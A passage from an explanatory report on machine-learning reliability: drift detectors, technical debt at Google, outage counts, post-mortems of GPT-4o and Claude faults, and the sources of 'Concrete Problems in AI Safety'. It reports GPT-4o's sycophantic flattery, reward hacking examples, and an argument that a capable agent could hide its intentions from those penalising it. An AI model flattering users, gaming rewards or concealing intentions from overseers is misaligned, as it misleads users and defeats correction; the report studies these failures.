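| GAUSS (labels reverse, with noise) | 38.4 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 15.0 | 38.0 → 14.4 |
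| MIXED (labels reverse) | 10.0 → 11.1 | 24.0 → 6.5 | 49.1 → 46.5 |
| CIRCLES (gradual change) | 41.0 → 41.3 | 23.3 → 22.5 | 20.5 → 10.9 |

When all labels reverse, a model trained on the whole history learns from two contradictory sets of examples, so its error rate can approach 50 per cent. Discarding the old examples then helps greatly. When the change was gradual, discarding them gave the neural network almost no benefit. The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, gained little in any case and became slightly worse in three of the four streams shown.

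A test on real data used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. For the last day of records, a decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error rate of 18.7 per cent, and one trained on the last year had 12.5 per cent. Using the detector, which selected the most recent 3,836 records, gave an error rate of 10.4 per cent. This equalled the best result from a search that had access to the answers and tried 134 starting points. For the last week, the error rate was 19.9 per cent with the detector and 19.0 per cent with the search.

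Gama and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows whether or when the relation in these records changed. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues later questioned the field's real-world tests more broadly. In some well-known data sets, the same label tends to repeat from one record to the next, and the relation may hardly change. A method that favours recent records can do well on such data without detecting any drift.

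The evidence on false alarms is also limited. The detector raised none on census records collected at a single point in time, where the relation should be stable, but this test covers only one data set and one learning algorithm. Because the detector checks its threshold after every example, a false alarm is more likely somewhere in a long stream than at any single check.

Gama and Castillo improved on a single error rate by measuring the error separately in different regions of the input, such as the branches of a decision tree, because a change usually affects only some kinds of input. For the robot, this would mean separate detectors for day and night. The new polish would trigger the night detector even if the average error over all photographs had not yet risen.

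All these detectors need the correct label soon after each prediction. An electricity market supplies it within the hour, but a hospital may wait years to learn whether a patient had cancer. Companies that monitor models in production often have to watch the inputs instead, so they can miss a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same, as in the example of the unchanged photographs.

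### Large models in 2025 and 2026

The older formulas are of little practical use for the large neural networks of 2025 and 2026, because importance weights become unstable when the inputs have many features. If the mean of one normally distributed feature shifts by one standard deviation between training and use, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 2.7. If ten independent features each shift by that much, it falls by a factor of about 22,000, so a million weighted examples are only as useful as about 45 unweighted ones. A page of text can differ from the training data in far more than ten ways.

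The bound by Ben-David and colleagues has a similar problem. Its full version adds a term for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different classifications the set $\mathcal H$ can produce. For $D$ equal to one million, which is small by current standards, this term stays above 0.1 until there are about 80 billion examples from each domain.

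Developers of large models have mostly relied on broader training data and on further training for particular uses. Shimodaira's result partly justifies this, since a sufficiently flexible model needs no weights if its training data cover the inputs it will receive. Common algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning still use importance ratios. They divide an output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clip the ratio to prevent a few outputs from dominating the update.

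Drift detectors work on large models when their answers can be checked quickly, as with code that passes or fails its tests. They are harder to use on essays or advice, because someone must first decide what counts as an error. Low error rates on familiar kinds of tasks also cannot rule out goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

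## Reports from deployed systems: technical debt and outages

Drift detectors are meant to detect changes in the outside world, but the software around a deployed model also changes, and a fault there can look just like drift. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) attributes a large share of the apparent data shifts on companies' dashboards to internal errors, such as bugs in the code that prepares the data. Engineers have described many of these faults, mostly in informal reports with few statistics.

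The best-known reports came from Google. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues presented a short version at a workshop in 2014, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later cited. Sculley, Holt and colleagues published the full version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, in 2015. Their main idea was technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that takes shortcuts can release software sooner but has more maintenance to do later, much as a borrower has to pay interest. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems have all the usual maintenance problems, plus others that come from their dependence on data and that tools for checking code do not detect.

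The paper is an account of experience, and many of its examples are hypothetical. It gives no failure rates, no measure of debt, and no data for its suggestion that learning code might make up at most 5 per cent of a mature system. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) called the idea of compounding interest more poetic than precise.

### Models that depend on other models

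Programmers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing a program into parts with fixed interfaces. This works less well for a learned model, because its behaviour depends on all its inputs together. If one input changes, retraining can alter the weight of every other input. Sculley and colleagues called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to changes in learning settings and in the choice of training data.

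Suppose a courier company predicts delivery times by averaging two models with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The error of the average is about 7.1 minutes. An engineer then gives the first model the traffic data that the second already uses. The first model's error falls to 9 minutes, but the two models now tend to be wrong about the same trips. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average rises to 8.2 minutes. A test of the first model alone would show that it had improved, but not that the average had become less accurate.

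Sculley and colleagues therefore recommended watching how predictions change across many slices of the data. They pointed to a visualization tool that McMahan and colleagues described in a 2013 report on predicting clicks on Google's advertisements. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

A correction cascade starts when a team needs a model for a slightly different problem and trains a small correction on top of an existing model. Suppose the courier company predicts bicycle delivery times by adjusting its van model, which underestimates rush-hour trips by three minutes. The correction learns to add three minutes. When the van team fixes its model, the bicycle predictions become three minutes too long. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. The team can avoid this by training a single model with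 inputs that distinguish vans from bicycles, or by building a separate model for bicycles.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's predictions without its maintainers' knowledge, for instance by reading them from a log. Suppose the billing software refunds customers whose parcels arrive more than ten minutes after the predicted time. If the van team switches to more optimistic predictions, refunds will rise, and the cause may take a long time to find. Access controls can prevent this, but Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers facing a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

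The consumer also depends on data that may change without notice. Suppose a traffic feed reports speeds that are 10 per cent too high, and the delivery model has learned to compensate by lengthening its estimates. When the feed's owner corrects the speeds, every estimate becomes 10 per cent too long. Sculley and colleagues called this an unstable data dependency. A team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the data until it has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date in the meantime.

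Inputs that hardly improve a model are also a risk. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new numbers in the model. A year later someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, without knowing that the model still relies on them for some products. Retraining the model with each input left out in turn would have shown that the old numbers were unnecessary. With another of McMahan and colleagues' tools, engineers labeled every data source and input so that automatic checks could trace what depended on each one before anyone deleted it.

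### Models that shape their own data

A deployed model can influence its own future training data. Sculley and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop. Huyen gives the example of a service that recommends songs. Suppose two songs, A and B, are equally popular, and listeners play whichever is listed first on 10 per cent of page views and the other on 4 per cent. If the model happens to put A first, 1,000 page views produce about 100 plays of A and 40 of B. A model trained on these counts will rate A two and a half times as popular as B and keep it first.

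The service can break the loop by randomizing part of the ranking. Suppose it puts B first on one page in ten, chosen at random. In 1,000 page views, B then gets about 10 plays from 100 appearances at the top, and A gets about 90 from 900. Dividing each song's plays by its probability of coming first gives 100 plays per 1,000 page views for both. For B, this is a counterfactual estimate of how many plays it would have had if it had always come first.

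In 2013 Bottou and colleagues used this approach to study advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It is the importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues used to test a new policy on old data, and it has the same weakness. The estimate for B depends on only 10 plays, so chance alone typically shifts it by about 30, compared with about 10 for A. Bandit algorithms, which adjust their exploration as they learn, would be the correct solution in theory, but Sculley and colleagues noted that they may not scale to the number of choices in real systems.

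Without randomization, the missing data can hide the error permanently. In another of Huyen's examples, a company interviews only the applicants that a model recommends. It never learns how the others would have done, so each new batch of hires seems to confirm the model's recommendations.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes what people click on, and the second learns from those clicks. The systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagined two investment firms whose models predict share prices, where a bug in one model changes what its firm buys and so affects the other. They considered hidden loops harder to deal with than direct ones. Randomizing one system's choices may not reveal the loop if the other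 side takes weeks to react, as advertisers might when they adjust their bids to a new auction system.

### Settings, old code and fixed thresholds

The settings of a large system specify which inputs it uses, which records it learns from and how it learns. In a mature system they can take up far more lines than the conventional code, and any line may contain a mistake. Sculley and colleagues listed typical complications, such as an input with faulty records from 14 to 17 September, another with no data before 7 October, and a third that is unavailable in live use and needs a substitute. An engineer who forgets the September fault will retrain the model on bad data. The researchers called such problems configuration debt, and recommended that teams review settings as carefully as code and check basic facts about them automatically.

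Old experiments cause similar trouble. Engineers can easily try out a new method by adding a branch to the live code, but abandoned branches accumulate. Twenty branches that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations, too many to test. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. This is the only failure for which the paper names a company and a sum of money, and its account of the case mentions no learned model.

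Sculley and colleagues recommended action limits for systems that bid or block messages automatically. When a system exceeds its limit, an alert prompts someone to investigate. They also warned against relying on people in urgent cases and thought automatic responses were often worth building. Knight lost about 10 million dollars a minute, so even a quick human response would have been expensive.

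A fixed threshold can fail when the model changes. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.9, which at launch is 2 per cent of all mail. After retraining, the model gives higher scores and the filter blocks 5 per cent, even though the model may rank messages as well as before. A team can avoid this by choosing the threshold again after each update, using labelled messages held out of training.

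Comparing the share of messages that the model predicts to be spam with the share that turns out to be spam would also catch the problem, because the two should match in a healthy system. Sculley and colleagues found this simple check surprisingly useful, especially when made separately for different slices of the data. It is not sufficient, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the average would pass. Like most drift detectors, the check also needs correct labels.

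### A rubric of 28 tests

The technical debt papers described many problems but few remedies. Sculley's *What's your ML Test Score?*, a talk at a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, proposed a set of practical tests. Breck, Cai and colleagues published a version the following year, *The ML Test Score*, with 28 tests in four groups of seven.

| Group | Example of a test | Failure it can catch |
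|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs have plausible values, such as an adult height between one and ten feet | corrupted records enter training |
| Model | Quality is good enough on every important slice | accuracy rises by 1% overall but falls by 50% in one country |
| Infrastructure | A new model handles a little live traffic before it handles all of it | the model needs code that the live servers lack |
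| Monitoring | Live inputs still have plausible values | a supplier changes its data format |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with seven points in each of three groups but one for monitoring scores 1.

Many of the tests correspond to the debts described in 2015. For example, teams should know what each input contributes and what burden it adds, and should measure how much a model's predictions worsen as it ages. Breck and colleagues also warned that a bug in the code that prepares an input may be almost impossible to detect if it affects both the training data and the test data.

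They checked the rubric by interviewing the maintainers of 36 systems at Google. No test was used by more than 80 per cent of the teams, though at least half of the teams had made some progress on most of the tests. These figures, among the few in this literature, show what teams did but not whether systems with high scores failed less often.

### Counting outages

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, came closer to measuring failures. They drew on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, and found that most had little to do with machine learning. According to Huyen, 60 of the 96 outages fell into this group. The causes were more often faults in distributed systems, where many computers share the work. For example, a scheduler might run jobs in the wrong order, or a program might join data from several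 sources incorrectly.

McGlohon (2021), a colleague at Google, summarized the same review differently in *Demystifying ML in Production*, with 30 per cent of outages inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent to distributed systems. Huyen's count leaves 37.5 per cent related to machine learning, but "inherent" is probably the stricter category. Papasian and Underwood classified outages both by whether they involved machine learning and by whether they involved distributed systems, so McGlohon's two categories may overlap. On either account, machine learning was the main cause of well under half of the outages.

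The review doesn't show that machine learning was responsible for well under half of the harm, because it counted outages without weighting them by their damage and could include only failures that someone had noticed and recorded. Slightly worse predictions from a model may never set off the kind of alarm that a server crash triggers within minutes. Underwood (2021) said in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents first come to light in public. Huyen considers failures specific to machine learning rarer than others but more dangerous, because they are hard to detect and fix.

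Most companies probably keep worse records of failures than Google does. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners said they did not monitor their models' performance in production. A company that does not monitor its models will have few failures to report, even if its customers experience many.

### Post-mortems of language models

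Developers of large language models have since published detailed accounts of their own failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

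An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the users' ratings have a weight of 10 per cent, the candid answer scores 0.6 points higher overall. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A moderate change in the weights has made training favour flattery, even though the main signal still rates the candid answer higher.

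The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the role of the thumbs-up signal remains a plausible inference.

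In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models without any change to the models. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent on 31 August. Another fault, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

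The remaining fault was a compiler bug. Claude chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a shortlist of the most probable ones, and the bug sometimes removed the most probable token from that list. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic was slow to find the faults because each one produced different symptoms on different hardware. Its tests were also not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, complaining that the test for the compiler bug only printed its results instead of checking them. By then Anthropic's head of reliability was Todd Underwood, who had helped count Google's outages five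 years earlier.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had another run of problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, then reversed this a month later after complaints. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

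On 16 April, after weeks of testing had found no harm, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a wider set of tests, and on one test they found that the added instruction had lowered performance by 3 per cent. This is better evidence of cause than OpenAI had offered, because the engineers isolated a single change.

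Both companies were explaining faults that their customers had already noticed, so their accounts provide little evidence of how often quality drops without complaints. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticized Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problems with Claude Code. Comparing causes as Papasian and Underwood did would require a full count of incidents, which neither company published.

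### How much the 2015 paper foresaw

Most of these failures resemble something in the technical debt paper, some of them only loosely.

| Failure | Main cause | Closest match in the 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | a new reward signal combined with other changes | entanglement, direct feedback loop |
| Misrouted requests | traffic sent to servers with the wrong settings | configuration debt |
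| Stray foreign characters | misconfigured servers | configuration debt |
| Missing tokens | a compiler bug behind a workaround | correction cascade, loosely |
| Less reasoning by default | a decision about the product | none |
| Lost reasoning | a caching bug hidden by two experiments | experimental code, in part |
| Limit on message length | an instruction that interacted with others | entanglement |

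The matches are weak evidence of foresight. "Changing Anything Changes Everything" fits almost any case where an update makes a model worse, and it does not help an engineer predict which update will. Several of the causes were ordinary software faults, as in most of the outages at Google.

The paper's advice on monitoring has held up better. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015 that tests before release are not enough and that teams must monitor the live system. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. But comparing predicted and observed labels works for spam and advertising and has no direct equivalent for open-ended conversation, where a question can have many good answers.

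Unstable data dependencies have also become more common, because many companies now build products on models that other companies run. Murphy and Underwood point out that the system called GPT-4o at 16:18 may not be the same system at 18:16. The provider may have changed the model, its instructions or its safety filters in between, and most customers cannot easily tell. The 2015 remedy of keeping a frozen copy works only if the provider offers fixed versions of the model and leaves everything around them, such as the instructions and filters, unchanged.

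The sycophantic GPT-4o update exposed a more serious gap. The 2015 paper treats feedback loops as a source of misleading data, and its monitoring methods depend on engineers being able to recognize a good result. Breck and colleagues also required teams to check that better test scores lead to better results with real users. The update would probably have passed that check too, because it did well in OpenAI's tests and the users who tried it liked it, but their approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them.

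## What the founding texts of AI safety took from the older work

The sycophantic GPT-4o passed its tests because they did not measure sycophancy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described failures of this kind nine years earlier, alongside problems that engineers had studied for decades. It reviews some of the earlier work and lists 170 references, so it offers more evidence than any other founding text of what the new field took from that work.

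### Five problems with unequal histories

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | knock over a vase because that is quicker |
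| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| The true objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | clean an office with harsh factory chemicals |

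"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called safe exploration "arguably the most studied of the problems we discuss" and reviewed the literature on distributional shift at length. It found less prior work on side effects and reward hacking, and described its own suggestions for those problems as preliminary. One reason it gave for the smaller literature was that a simple environment contains little to damage, and a simple program may not be able to cheat dangerously.

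The newer problems were still close to older mathematics. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues wrote that the designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and they considered giving the robot a limited budget of impact. In a constrained MDP, such a budget is the limit $d$ on an expected cost. They did not cite the theory of constrained MDPs at this point, but it would not have given them the cost function they lacked, one that covers every possible side effect.

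The simplest penalty for side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the distance between the present state and the starting state. A robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by others, for instance by putting back a chair somebody else had moved. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The paper also discusses limiting the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. Empowerment reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit.

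They suggested countering reward hacking by combining several reward functions, for example by taking the lowest value. That is a worst-case criterion over rewards, much as a robust MDP takes the worst case over transition probabilities. They cited a chapter on multi-objective optimization for combining rewards. Neither example proves that they rediscovered an older idea, since both methods are simple enough for anyone to think of, but they did not connect either method to the existing theory.

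### The 170 references

The following count is original to this report. It sorts each reference by how Amodei and colleagues used it, and some entries could reasonably go in another row.

| Subject | References |
|---|---|
| Safe reinforcement learning, robust control and verification | 19 |
| Dataset shift and related statistics, econometrics and causal inference | 49 |
| Reliability of deployed machine learning | 3 |
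| AI safety and long-term risk, including critics | 29 |
| Privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy | 23 |
| General machine learning | 42 |
| Other | 5 |

The top three rows contain 71 references, or 42 per cent of the list. This share overstates the influence of reliability research, because many of the 49 entries in the second row come from econometrics and causal inference, where researchers were not trying to make learning systems safe.

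The 19 entries in the top row include García and Fernández's survey, three papers on robust MDPs, two on reachability analysis, a book on H-infinity control, and Tamar and colleagues' CVaR method. They also include Moldovan and Abbeel's work on returning safely and two papers from the group that flew quadrotors with SafeOpt. Altman's book on constrained MDPs, Heger's worst-case criterion, and Howard and Matheson's exponential utility are missing, as is the work of Doyle, Borkar, Mihatsch and Neuneier, and Geibel and Wysotzki.

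Thirteen of the 19 date from 2012 or later, and none is older than 1999. The references on shift go back much further, to a 1923 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and 1949 work on estimation, so Amodei and colleagues were willing to cite old work. They probably left out older reinforcement learning papers because they referred readers to two reviews, García and Fernández's and a shorter one by Pecka and Svoboda, and said that they would not cover the same ground extensively. The longer review discusses the work of Heger and of Geibel and Wysotzki.

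### Awareness and use

A citation in a founding text proves that at least one author knew the work existed, but not that anyone used it or read it closely. One of the 170 references is apparently a mistake. It is cited for the generalized method of moments, a statistical technique, but is a chapter on networks in a handbook of economic sociology.

Amodei and colleagues also cited the work on robust MDPs loosely. They cited Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, for "robust policy improvement" when discussing a designer who tries to improve a safe but mediocre policy. The methods in those two papers need no starting policy and find the policy with the best worst-case performance across plausible models. Amodei and colleagues mentioned H-infinity control only as seemingly related to exploring within safe bounds.

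A missing citation is equally weak evidence that a writer didn't know the work. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Stanford, had published a method with Russ Tedrake in 2012 for verifying noisy nonlinear systems, so he knew more control theory than the short list suggests. A better test of whether the paper used a cited work is whether an argument would fail without it. By that test, the discussion of shift depends far more on earlier research than the discussion of exploration does.

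### Shift and feedback loops

Amodei and colleagues began with Shimodaira's importance weights and raised two familiar objections, that the weights can be unstable and that nobody can test for covariate shift without new labels. They considered the second especially serious for safety, because a model could fail without anyone noticing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on econometrics for methods that make only partial assumptions about the data. For example, a designer might assume that a prediction's errors average zero at every input, but nothing else about their distribution. If the true relation between input and output is a straight line, this assumption is enough to find the line, which remains the best predictor when the mix of inputs changes.

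They were also interested in estimating a model's error rate without any labels. Suppose three programs classify floors as slippery or safe, each is right with probability $a$, and they make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

If every pair of programs agrees on 82 per cent of new photographs, and they do better than guessing, each must be right 90 per cent of the time. If agreement falls to 58 per cent, each is right only 70 per cent of the time. Amodei and colleagues liked this approach because it can give a warning even when accurate prediction is hopeless.

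However, independence is as hard to check as covariate shift. In the earlier example of a new floor polish that does not show in photographs, the three programs would still agree 82 per cent of the time, and the estimate would stay at 90 per cent.

The three references on deployed systems are the 2014 workshop version of Sculley and colleagues' paper and talks by Léon Bottou and Percy Liang. Amodei and colleagues used the Sculley paper twice. One use is in their discussion of distributional shift, where it supports the idea that a learned system should come with a contract, a stated set of conditions under which it will work. Most systems have only an implicit contract that the data in use will match the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely true.

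The other use was more original. Sculley and colleagues had treated feedback loops as a maintenance problem, mainly as a source of misleading data. Amodei and colleagues treated them as a problem with the objective and classed them as a form of reward hacking. Their example was a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them even more popular. They considered this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

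### Reasons for going further

Amodei and colleagues accepted that designers could often make exploration safe with a few rules. For example, a designer can make a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them. But Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every way a program that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail.

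"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that a learner should be able to recognize many dangers from general knowledge. In its example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and it takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer. SafeOpt and Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover had no such knowledge beyond what their designers put into the model. PI-SRL needed no list of hazards but could not tell a harmless unfamiliar state from a dangerous one.

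Their other reason was the growing use of deep neural networks. They noted that risk-sensitive criteria had not yet been tested with such networks, but expected some methods, including the CVaR policy gradient, to work in principle. They called for extending the older methods and proposed a varied set of test environments in which careless agents would come to harm. Helicopter competitions and rover simulations already served this purpose to some extent, but an agent could learn the particular dangers of one simulator without learning to avoid danger in general.

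For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a model to predict the reward from a small number of human evaluations, and cited a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues that had tried a version of this. The approach later became standard for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgments.

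### Calls to arms, 1994 to 2015

The earliest of the related texts, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), came from researchers in automated planning. They borrowed the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and asked how to define harm formally, how a program could avoid it without an impractical amount of computation, and what the program should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals. They also warned that the public would not accept autonomous programs without good reason to believe they were safe. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) replied in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, at a workshop on software agents.

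Three founding texts cite this paper, but none uses its technical treatment of harm. Russell and colleagues quoted its warning as a reason for more research. Amodei and colleagues listed the paper among related efforts and noted that it mainly concerned classical planning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) responded to the warning by asking what would happen if society failed to reject unsafe systems. Their paper, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of AI more capable than people.

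Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which MIRI announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* in December 2014, is the clearest case of a founding text that did not use the older work. None of its 56 references comes from safe reinforcement learning or control theory. The closest are two defence standards, which they cited when noting that engineers often use formal logic for systems such as autopilots. Their topics included how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

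This was partly a deliberate division of labour. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few others were studying, and left out program verification because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". They may have thought the same of safe reinforcement learning, but they did not mention it. They also believed that theory should come first. They argued that no chess program searches every possible game, but without the idea of a search tree nobody could explain why a program's shortcuts should work.

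The founding texts also contain an objection to penalty methods in general. If designers punish a very capable agent for trying to take control, it has a reason to hide its intentions until they can no longer punish it. A penalty on deception would encourage behaviour just outside the formal definition of deception. The theory of Lagrange multipliers does not address this problem, because it assumes that the cost signal is accurate whatever the agent does.

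Russell and colleagues drew more on engineering. Their 85 references include a textbook on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as it learns about the machine, and work on verifying hybrid systems and neural networks. They considered this research highly relevant but thought it had the same weakness as statistical learning theory, whose guarantees mostly cover simple settings and require impractically large samples. They cited no work on constrained MDPs, although Altman's book on the subject was by then 16 years old. They also didn't cite García and Fernández's survey, but it appeared in the same year, so its absence means little.

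The paper cites control engineers mostly under its short-term priorities and MIRI's reports mostly under its long-term ones. Its headings use "control" to mean people's ability to correct or stop a system, whereas control engineers use it to mean keeping a machine on course.

In June 2015 Steinhardt tried to connect long-term and short-term concerns in an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He argued that part of AI safety was ordinary engineering, and that machine learning did not yet meet the standards people expect of a bridge. Its models were opaque, hard to divide into parts, fragile and poorly understood. He quoted Sculley and colleagues' "Changing Anything Changes Everything" on the difficulty of dividing them. He cited Daumé and Marcu on fragility, because their program for finding names in text was 92 per cent accurate on one collection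 and 58 per cent on another that looked similar.

Steinhardt called the rest extraordinary engineering, for systems that might cause a global catastrophe. Here he argued that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values. A system with a false belief will sooner or later make a wrong prediction and can correct itself, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. Steinhardt's essay has only 20 references, including work on technical debt, domain adaptation, robust optimization and MIRI's agenda. Amodei and colleagues credited the essay as one of the inspirations for their paper.

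### People who moved between the groups

The acknowledgements show closer personal ties to people concerned with AI safety than to researchers in the older fields. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems", read a draft of Steinhardt's essay, as did Soares of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. "Concrete Problems" thanks 29 people, including researchers from MIRI and several AI companies. None of the 29 wrote or co-wrote any of the 19 works on safe reinforcement learning, control and verification, which suggests that knowledge of this work came mostly from reading.

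Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on helicopters and safe exploration, was one exception. He co-wrote "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), in which a robot must infer a person's goals while helping to achieve them. Amodei and colleagues cited that paper as one approach to side effects. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, was another exception. He commented on the research priorities of Russell and colleagues and then helped organize a workshop with MIRI staff.

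From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* lists talks by established AI researchers such as Russell, Dietterich and Bart Selman, as well as by Christiano and researchers from the two institutes. The second week's theme was robustness, including the failure of standard guarantees when test data differ from training data. None of the listed talks was about constrained or risk-sensitive decision processes.

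The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" followed on 23 June at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York, the same week Google announced "Concrete Problems". Its organizers were Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked for work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring, the main subjects of the literature on shift and deployed systems. One of the workshop's papers, on repairing a trained model so that it satisfies a safety property, is among the 19 references in the top row of the count.

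MIRI was changing its approach at the same time. A new agenda by Taylor and colleagues (2016) covered eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. Many of these areas already interested the wider machine learning community, which MIRI would have considered a reason to leave them out two years earlier.

Open Philanthropy and two Cambridge-based centres funded a second workshop, held in Barcelona on 9 December, where Sculley presented the first version of the ML test rubric. Steinhardt's call for the workshop (2016) added value learning to the list of themes, and Anca Dragan gave an invited talk, *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016). One of the Cambridge sponsors, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted 29 papers and described the workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field.

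The December call invited researchers in human-robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems, but did not mention reinforcement learning or control theory. The abstract for the next year's ICML workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, listed reinforcement learning first among the fields the workshop was meant to bring together.

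## What citation and keyword counts show about the two literatures

The reference lists and workshop programmes of 2014 to 2016 show what a few dozen people had read. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can cover thousands of papers, and several groups have applied it to AI safety. Depending on the study, safe reinforcement learning is missing from AI safety, a small topic within it, or one of its four main themes.

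### Three studies and three answers

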